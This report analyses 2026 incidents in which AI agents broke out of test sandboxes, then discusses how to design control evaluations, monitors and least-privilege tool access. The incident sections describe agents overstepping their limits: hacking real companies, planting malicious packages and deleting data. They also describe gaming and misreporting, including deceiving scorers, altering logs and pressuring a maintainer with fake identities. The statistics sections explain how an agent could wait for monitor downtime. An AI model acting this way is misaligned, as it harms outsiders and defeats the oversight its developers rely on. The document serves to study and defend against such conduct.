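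On either account, the agents were trying to pass their test, but they were mistaken about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. Many of the agents could have submitted a correct flag days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents altered parts of the records of their own actions. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, with only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. That finding is less secure because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The agents that read them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

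### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought down the package service. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were communicating again.

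OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests, so the agents did not have to get past them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company refined its monitors using what it learned while investigating the incident.

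OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and added network controls meant to stop one compromised service from opening a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

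### Four incidents with Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in this search of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that the search had missed. A much wider search afterwards found no others as severe. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside company, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. They also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

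Anthropic describes what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and in the most aggressive of these it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
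- An internal research model lost contact with its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into another organisation's machine.

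Anthropic had intended to isolate these models, but no working restriction blocked their access to the internet, so reaching it was not circumvention. Breaking into the companies' systems was circumvention, because those systems had their own protections, even if some were weak.

It is harder to establish whether the models could tell that the systems were real. Anthropic's first account, published on 30 July, relied largely on what the models had written at the time. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure.

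### Rerunning the models with different evidence

Anthropic then tested that judgement. Its researchers took the record of an incident, cut it off at a chosen point and changed some of the evidence the model had just received. They let the model continue from there many times and used another model to classify what it did each time. If a model attacked only because it thought its target was simulated, clear signs that the target was real should have made it stop.

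In the table below, the figures for Mythos 5 start just before it committed to publishing the package, and the figures for Opus 4.7 start when it encountered the real company.

| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was real | 0% |
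| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Mythos 5 noted in 88% of the reruns with stronger signs that the target might be real, compared with about 11% without them, but it was no less likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

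Opus 4.7 had a different problem: it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. It already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but it mostly held back once the record indicated that the company had not agreed. Most of what remained in the 23% was reading, such as browsing public pages. The error was still careless, because Opus 4.7 almost never questioned the assumption on its own.

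The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps during the run. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once committed to a plan.

A reminder of the task's limits had a similarly short-lived effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when three more steps of its own work came in between. This is a concern for any office that relies on a rule at the top of a long conversation.

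### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm. The company also says its claims about what its models believed were too strong, given that it based them on the models' own statements.

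The reruns also make one part of the first account less encouraging. Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When the researchers restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

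In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed the same model to end a broken task without a penalty, and it always did so within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that the model was trying to finish the exercise and had no separate goal of attacking outsiders.

These experiments are limited because the edited records could not fully reproduce the original environments, and because the reruns began after the model had already taken many questionable steps, which may have made further ones more likely. Anthropic also looked for unstated beliefs in the models' internal activations. It found weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims about a simulation, but the tools it used can produce false explanations. The reruns are more convincing because they compare the same model's behavior under different conditions.

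Anthropic did not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's unusual behaviour. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found more usable. It now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the behaviour.

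### How often newer models do the same

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like break into an outsider's system, plant malicious software or deceive a person. Mythos 5 had severely harmful runs 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

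Anthropic warns against reading these percentages as rates for ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that its situation was fake in some way. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a test is less dangerous than the figures imply. But Mythos 5 had wrongly decided that the real internet was a simulation, so it offers little protection if a model behaves badly only when it believes nothing is at stake.

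Anthropic also simulated the Hugging Face incident. None of its released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking learned in training contributed to the real attack, although the simulation was much simpler than the real incident.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

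The agents in the incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026 were not isolated from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually does when measuring a model's full capabilities.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 is far below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation. The two tests used different tasks and counted different actions, but the gap is a further reason to treat the higher figure as the result of deliberate provocation.

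In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

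AISI stresses that the agent did not escape its sandbox, and the agent had permission to go online. But it did circumvent other people's safeguards when it got around some of the network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. It also tried to defeat the project's human review through deception, but failed. Its permission to go online to download tools did not extend to deceiving people, although nobody had told it this.

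AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls the evidence so far mixed. It is more confident that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

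AISI also criticises its own preparation. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour, but it had no live monitoring of the agents' actions. It is now introducing that, tighter network controls, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

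### Scheming, over-eagerness or poor engineering

People who have studied these incidents disagree about what they show. One possibility is that the models were scheming against the people overseeing them. In the OpenAI case, agents knowingly broke rules, gained powerful access, altered some of their records and alerted nobody. AISI's agent deceived people directly, and Scientific American reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

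People can be alarmed by the incidents without believing that the AI systems were scheming. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by one of the independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly prosaic.

Others see agents that pursued their tasks too eagerly. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", which suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Anthropic similarly found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents.

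A third explanation is poor engineering. Anthropic's models would not have reached the internet if someone had checked the connection. OpenAI gave very persistent agents tasks that may have been impossible, left its best monitors off and missed early warnings. Küsters argues that the risk comes from how much freedom people give a model to act autonomously, not from the language model itself.

These explanations are compatible. Poor engineering explains why the agents were able to do harm, while over-eagerness explains why they tried. A model could also be scheming in a badly built test environment. Küsters therefore contrasts the model and its permissions too sharply. In Anthropic's reruns, different models behaved very differently with the same permissions, and in its simulations Mythos 5 did far more harm than its successors.

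The evidence for over-eagerness is stronger than the evidence for scheming. The agents were mostly working on their own tasks or those of other agents, and most of the known concealment was aimed at an automated scorer or at getting a particular piece of code approved. The Claude models also tended to stop when given a clear prohibition or a permitted way to give up. Over-eagerness explains this behaviour without a hidden long-term goal, but scheming isn't ruled out, since a scheming model would have a reason to obey whenever disobedience would expose it.

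Over-eagerness is still misalignment, because developers do not want models to attack strangers to finish an exercise. Blaming the incident on over-eagerness also gives little reassurance about control. OpenAI's isolation failed against agents that were mostly trying to pass a test and that discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. A scheming model of the same ability could have taken the same route, and it would have had more reason to hide it.

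## How an evaluation judges a system with tools

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before its agents escaped, and Anthropic had audited its models before releasing them. Anthropic says its audit did not find misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed. An office deciding whether to trust its maintenance agent has far less expertise than either company, so it needs to know which test to use and how far to rely on a good result.

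### Designing a control evaluation

Suppose the office wants to know whether its safety measures would keep home addresses from outsiders now that the agent can share files. It first defines an outcome to prevent that someone can check for, such as a person outside the office obtaining a home address from a ticket. "The agent behaves responsibly" would be too vague a criterion, because two evaluators could read the same record and disagree about whether the agent met it. The office should also decide how much risk it will accept before the evaluation, or it may be tempted to pick a limit that the results meet.

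Next, the office lists every tool, credential and network connection the agent has, including any it inherits from the account it runs under. The list should also include the people and other agents that act on its output. The office can then work out what the agent can reach, and therefore which routes to the addresses the test has to cover. The test will probably miss any route the list omits.

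The evaluators then assume that the model will try to get the addresses to an outsider. They instruct or train a model to do this and give it time to find a way, rather than waiting to see whether it tries unprompted.

Evaluators have to test the agent with the permissions it will have in actual use, including the same accounts, harness, network settings and monitor, and the same delay before anyone responds to an alarm at night. They can use invented addresses and a test account for the outsider. But if they give the agent a weaker credential as a precaution, their result won't apply to the system the office plans to run.

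Finally, the evaluators record attempts, successes, detections and the loss of usefulness. The table below shows invented results for two versions of the file-sharing tool, each tested in 200 attack runs and on 200 ordinary tickets.

| | Links anyone can open | Links only staff can open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs in which the agent tried to expose an address | 180 | 180 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 27 | 0 |
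| Attempts that the monitor detected | 150 | 150 |
| Ordinary tickets completed | 190 | 181 |

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. If the agent had tried in only five runs, the zero in the second column would mostly be evidence that the attack was weak. The monitor missed one attempt in six, so when links were staff-only, that restriction alone had to stop those attempts. The last row shows that the restriction also left nine tickets unfinished, perhaps because contractors without staff accounts could not open their installation guides.

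The results no longer apply once the office adds a tool, widens a credential, revises the harness or installs a stronger model. In a June progress report, METR (2026) similarly considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising for risks from misalignment than the current standard of assessing a single model at its public release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, with permissions that no customer will have.

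### What capability and propensity tests can support

A capability test measures whether the model could cause the outcome at all. If it clearly could not, restrictions would be unnecessary, but this is hard to establish. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

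To show that a model can't do something, evaluators need tasks that it fails for lack of ability, and a strong model fails few tasks for that reason. In any case, the office can't claim that the model is unable to share a ticket, because a model that can share an installation guide can also share a ticket.

Propensity tests examine what a model chooses to do. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in high-stakes simulations, and describe cases in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. These cases show that the models can make such choices, which is reason enough to look for the cause. They do not show how often models would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers built the situations. CSIS, a US think tank, also concedes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that the most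 concerning behaviours appear only in deliberately constructed stress tests. CSIS is more worried that the researchers can neither fully explain these behaviours nor confidently prevent them.

The office could instead run its agent on a fair sample of ordinary tickets and count the mistakes. A low error rate would justify using the agent for work where an occasional mistake is tolerable, but it would not rule out that the model is hiding its intentions.

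A good result in a control evaluation supports only the claim that an attacker about as capable as the one in the test would rarely succeed with the same permissions. This claim doesn't depend on the model's intentions. The result doesn't show whether the model is honest or good at its job, and it doesn't carry over to a different set of tools.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

No attempt succeeded against the staff-only links, but 180 attempts could easily miss a rare failure. Let p be the chance of failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

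(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For the 180 attempts, the bound is about 1.7%. For 1,000 clean runs it is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million clean runs. The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

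The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. But the results of different runs often share a cause. In OpenAI's July incident, hundreds of agents exchanged messages and took part in the same attack, so their failures were far from independent. A thousand clean runs on one sandbox can likewise depend on a single setting, and if somebody changes it, later runs may all fail.

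A measured failure rate can be especially misleading when a model chooses when to misbehave. Suppose the office's monitor is restarting during one run in every thousand, and nothing else would stop a leak. An agent that makes mistakes at random will make about a thousandth of them while the monitor is down. An agent that is trying to leak an address and can tell when the monitor is down will behave perfectly in 999 runs and leak the address in the remaining one. A test of 1,000 runs at random times has a 37% chance of missing every restart. If the test includes a restart, the evaluators will record a failure rate of about 0.1%, even though the agent's strategy works every time it is used.

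An agent could wait to attack until conditions favor it, and adding more ordinary runs is a slow way to find such a strategy. Evaluators do better to look for the worst conditions the agent could wait for, such as a restarting monitor or an absent reviewer, and run the attack under them. Control has to hold for every strategy the model could follow, and an average over random runs can hide one that defeats the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

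### Ten harmful runs in a million

An operator also relies on a monitor to detect harmful runs. When harmful runs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. For example, if 10 runs in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 9 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
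|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

There are 9 true alarms among about 10,000 false ones, or roughly one in 1,100. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and a person who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may not read the next one carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with the tasks used to train the company's models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

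Raising the monitor's catch rate to 100% would add one true alarm, while cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. A company can also have a second monitor check the alarms from the first. If both have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. People can read that many, but nearly two of the ten harmful runs now escape instead of one.

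The 90% is an estimate. If evaluators try a monitor on 20 known harmful runs and it catches 18, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Known cases may also be easier to catch than unfamiliar ones. If a monitor reads a model's written reasoning, how well it works also depends on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic tries never to train on that reasoning, to avoid teaching concealment, but found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally done so.

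### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic faced the problem of rare events when it searched its test records for incidents like OpenAI's. To disclose any incidents quickly, it first had AI agents search them, but the agents missed the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. Staff came across these runs only while gathering records for METR.

The company then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9% of the total. Claude reviewed all of the flagged records and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, so if each run is one record, about one in 1.3 million flagged records belonged to an incident.

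The wider search is much better evidence than the narrow one, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of it. If the search has an independent probability r of finding each serious incident, it finds all four with probability r⁴, which is above 5% whenever r is above about 47%. A search that misses half of all serious incidents would still find these four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it planned the search, so the search may do worse on other kinds of incidents.

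### Failures that appeared only in long runs

The model that OpenAI stopped using for a time in 2026 shows how a test can differ from real use. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. When it reached the limits of a sandbox, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

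In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the connection, but after an hour the model found a weakness and submitted its work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and later used the method. Earlier models had given up on submitting, and a test that ended after half an hour would have shown the sandbox holding.

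Long runs also change what evaluators should count. Suppose they check 1,000 separate actions and find no violations, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate per action. An agent working overnight might take 1,000 actions, and at 0.3% each, the chance of at least one violation is 95%. The test result is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate for whole runs.

Checking more single actions would lower that figure, but it would miss the harmful sequences of individually acceptable steps that led OpenAI to monitor whole runs. An evaluator who judges whole runs has to let each one finish before scoring it, so each data point takes more resources and three million clean runs become even less realistic.

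OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's performance on these led to safer behaviour in real use. Developers seldom publish this comparison between test results and real use, though it is the most important one for any test.

OpenAI's replay of earlier failures is less conclusive. The model did not always attempt the same misaligned action again, partly by chance and partly because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original environment. The replay, rather than the safeguards, may therefore explain some of the cases in which the model did not misbehave. The severity ratings are also debatable. OpenAI rated one miss as low severity even though the model had issued a command to shut down every program it was able to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but the miss was more serious if judged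 by what the model attempted.

OpenAI restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not give the number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt work less often. That is sensible, but each adjustment makes the system slightly different from the one in the replay.

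### Models that recognise a test

Even a long and realistic test can mislead if the model realises that it is being tested. In a propensity test, the model might then behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. In a capability test, it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. False good behaviour is less of a problem in a control evaluation, but sandbagging can still make the safety measures look stronger than they are.

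Some evidence suggests that models adjust their answers to their audience. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its part in the summer's incidents, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because a change of wording can also change a model's answers for trivial reasons. In its August report, Anthropic says that one limit of its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

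Evaluators can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results, but they have to think of the right situation first. Anthropic's models went wrong in cybersecurity exercises that mixed realistic and artificial signs and had no permitted solution, a situation the company had never tested. It has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

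### Broken tasks and open sandboxes

If a task has no permitted solution, the agent can only break a rule or give up. The rate of rule-breaking is then weak evidence of how the agent handles tasks it could complete honestly. Such defects are common. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks and chances to cheat.

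Removing every impossible task would cause the opposite error, because real work includes some. For example, somebody may ask the maintenance agent to repair a computer that the office has already thrown away. Evaluators should know which tasks are impossible, give the agent an acceptable way to stop, and report the results for these tasks separately.

A sandbox with an open connection is dangerous to outsiders even if no model has ever broken out of it. Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its standard sandbox. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in on other systems. The company concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

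In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Evaluators run the model in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Exceptions that allow internet access need separate arrangements with Anthropic.
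- They confirm that the task is solvable in principle.
- They state the scope in every prompt, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. They word these limits as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. The monitor knows the scope, and if a run goes outside it, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

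Anthropic follows these practices too. Live monitoring is a large change for the company, which used to watch some high-risk tests as they ran but mostly reviewed a sample of records afterwards. In its trials, the new monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A monitor that reads records after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated.

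Following the practices also changes what a test measures. A model that stays within limits when the prompt spells them out may not do so in an office that gives it only two lines of instructions. A monitor that ends the run at the first violation prevents harm, but evaluators can't see what the model would have done next. An operator who wants to rely on such a test should either keep the same prompt and monitor in deployment or have the test repeated without them, which requires an even better sandbox.

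### What outside evaluators can see

A developer that tests its own system has an interest in the result, so governments and customers may want an outsider to check it. How much an outsider can establish depends on their access to the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

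| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal values | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

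Charnock and colleagues treat the time evaluators get separately. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability the model has. It can also reduce false positives, because evaluators have time to repeat a surprising test.

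These levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a control evaluation needs more access. A red team that wants to train the model to attack needs AL3. It also needs to know which credentials, network settings and monitors the deployed system has, which access to the model alone won't reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of this deeper access, which included OpenAI's code, internal documents and about a dozen interviews. The red team found gaps in the company's monitoring as of 21 July.

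Developers have security reasons to limit evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) assesses six types of evaluator access against seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. The study was done for RUSI, a British defence institute, with support from Google. Its severity ratings reflect the judgement of the experts consulted, not a count of real leaks. It recommends time limits and least privilege, which means giving evaluators only the access they need, much as the office should limit its agent's permissions.

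### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines claims about capability, alignment and control. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It expects its safety measures to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. It also considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in all contexts and has gone unnoticed. If a model did have such misalignment, which is the case control is meant for, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent catastrophic harm.

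In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

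METR and Anthropic agree that the risk was low, but METR's reason is less reassuring about the next model, which may be more capable. METR could not find the upper limit of capability even for Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers.

For the relatively light October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. METR had much more access for the work it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

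More access did not mean that the public could see more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore tell which of these conclusions require them to trust METR, but they often can't check the evidence themselves.

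Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

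METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes, but they don't answer the objection that METR has no authority over the company. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. If METR found that an agent at Anthropic had a dangerous combination of permissions, it could tell the company and publish a warning, but Anthropic would decide whether to remove those permissions.

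## When giving a model a tool is justified

An evaluation can show the office what its maintenance agent could do with a proposed tool, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent gets it. Often nobody really does. The tool is available, it might be useful, and no one objects. The office would do better to expect a reason from whoever wants the tool, and to grant the request only if four conditions hold:

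- The agent's task needs the tool.
- No narrower tool would do the job.
- Someone can undo the tool's effects, or catch a harmful use in time.
- Someone has examined what the tool makes possible in combination with the agent's existing tools.

"In time" has a fairly exact meaning here. A harmful use causes no damage if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm occurs.

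An outsider can open a public link within a minute of receiving it, so a weekly review of the agent's links is too slow. Weekly reviews might be quick enough for a tool that fills up a disk.

An administrator can check the four conditions without knowing how often the agent will misuse a tool. The office would need that rate to weigh each tool's benefits against its expected harm, and experiments have found rates from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the model and the wording of the request.

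### Three requests

Suppose the office's staff want to extend the maintenance agent in three ways.

| Request | Does the task need it? | Would something narrower do? | Can someone undo or catch harm? | Is it safe with the existing tools? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how much disk space a computer has left | Yes | No | It changes nothing | Yes | Granted |
| Run any command on staff computers, to clear full disks | Only in part | Yes | Often not | Nobody can tell | Narrowed |
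| Add software to the approved list | Arguably | No | Not in time | No | Refused |

The disk-space tool returns a number, which the agent can email only to colleagues. The administrator should still check which account the tool runs under.

Full disks cause many tickets, so there is a good reason for the request to run commands. But clearing a disk only requires removing temporary files. The office can instead supply a tool that moves those files to a holding folder and deletes them after 30 days, which gives their owner time to complain.

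The last request, for a tool that changes the list of approved software, would let the agent rewrite a restriction on its own actions. It is the most tempting request to grant because managers take days to approve unlisted software and people are waiting. A program is easy to take off the list again, but by then the agent may have installed it on every computer in the building. If the program publishes text on the web, the agent could use it to expose the home addresses in the tickets. Without the tool, the agent can still email managers for approval, though people will have to keep waiting.

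For some agents, the environment has to meet the conditions because the individual tools can't. A programming agent, for example, usually needs a shell, and nobody can list in advance every command it will run. If the agent works on a copy of the project inside a sandbox, with no credentials for live systems, a developer can undo nearly anything it does by deleting the copy.

### Least privilege, step by step

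To apply least privilege to an agent, the administrator gives it a separate account instead of an employee's, limits that account to particular folders and actions, sets its credentials to expire, and removes tools the agent no longer uses. Security engineers call privileges "standing" if they stay in place whether or not anyone needs them.

Even a well-chosen set of permissions is too broad for most of the steps in a job. The maintenance agent needs to send email when it has finished a repair. It doesn't need to while it is reading a ticket that may contain planted instructions. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose that software should decide before every step which tools the model can see. ("Capability" in their title means roughly what a permission is here.) They describe each tool by six items:

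t = (d, R, E, c, ρ, α)

Here d is the tool's description, R is the set of facts that must hold before it can run, E is the set of facts that hold after it runs, and c is its cost. The risk level ρ is low, medium or high, and α is the set of authorisations the tool requires, such as confirmation of an email's recipient.

The state s is the set of facts established so far, and the goal g is the set of facts the user wants. Running a tool adds its E to s. The software looks for a sequence of tools that leads from s to g, and chooses the one with the lowest score:

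score = (sum of c) + λ × (sum of risk)

Low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. The operator sets λ according to how cautious the agent should be. The software then takes F, the tools that could run next in the chosen sequence, and shows the model only

V = every t in F for which ρ is low or all of α is in s.

If this leaves no tools, the software gives the model one that can obtain the missing authorisation, for example by asking the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, the software offers no risky tools and reports that a person is needed.

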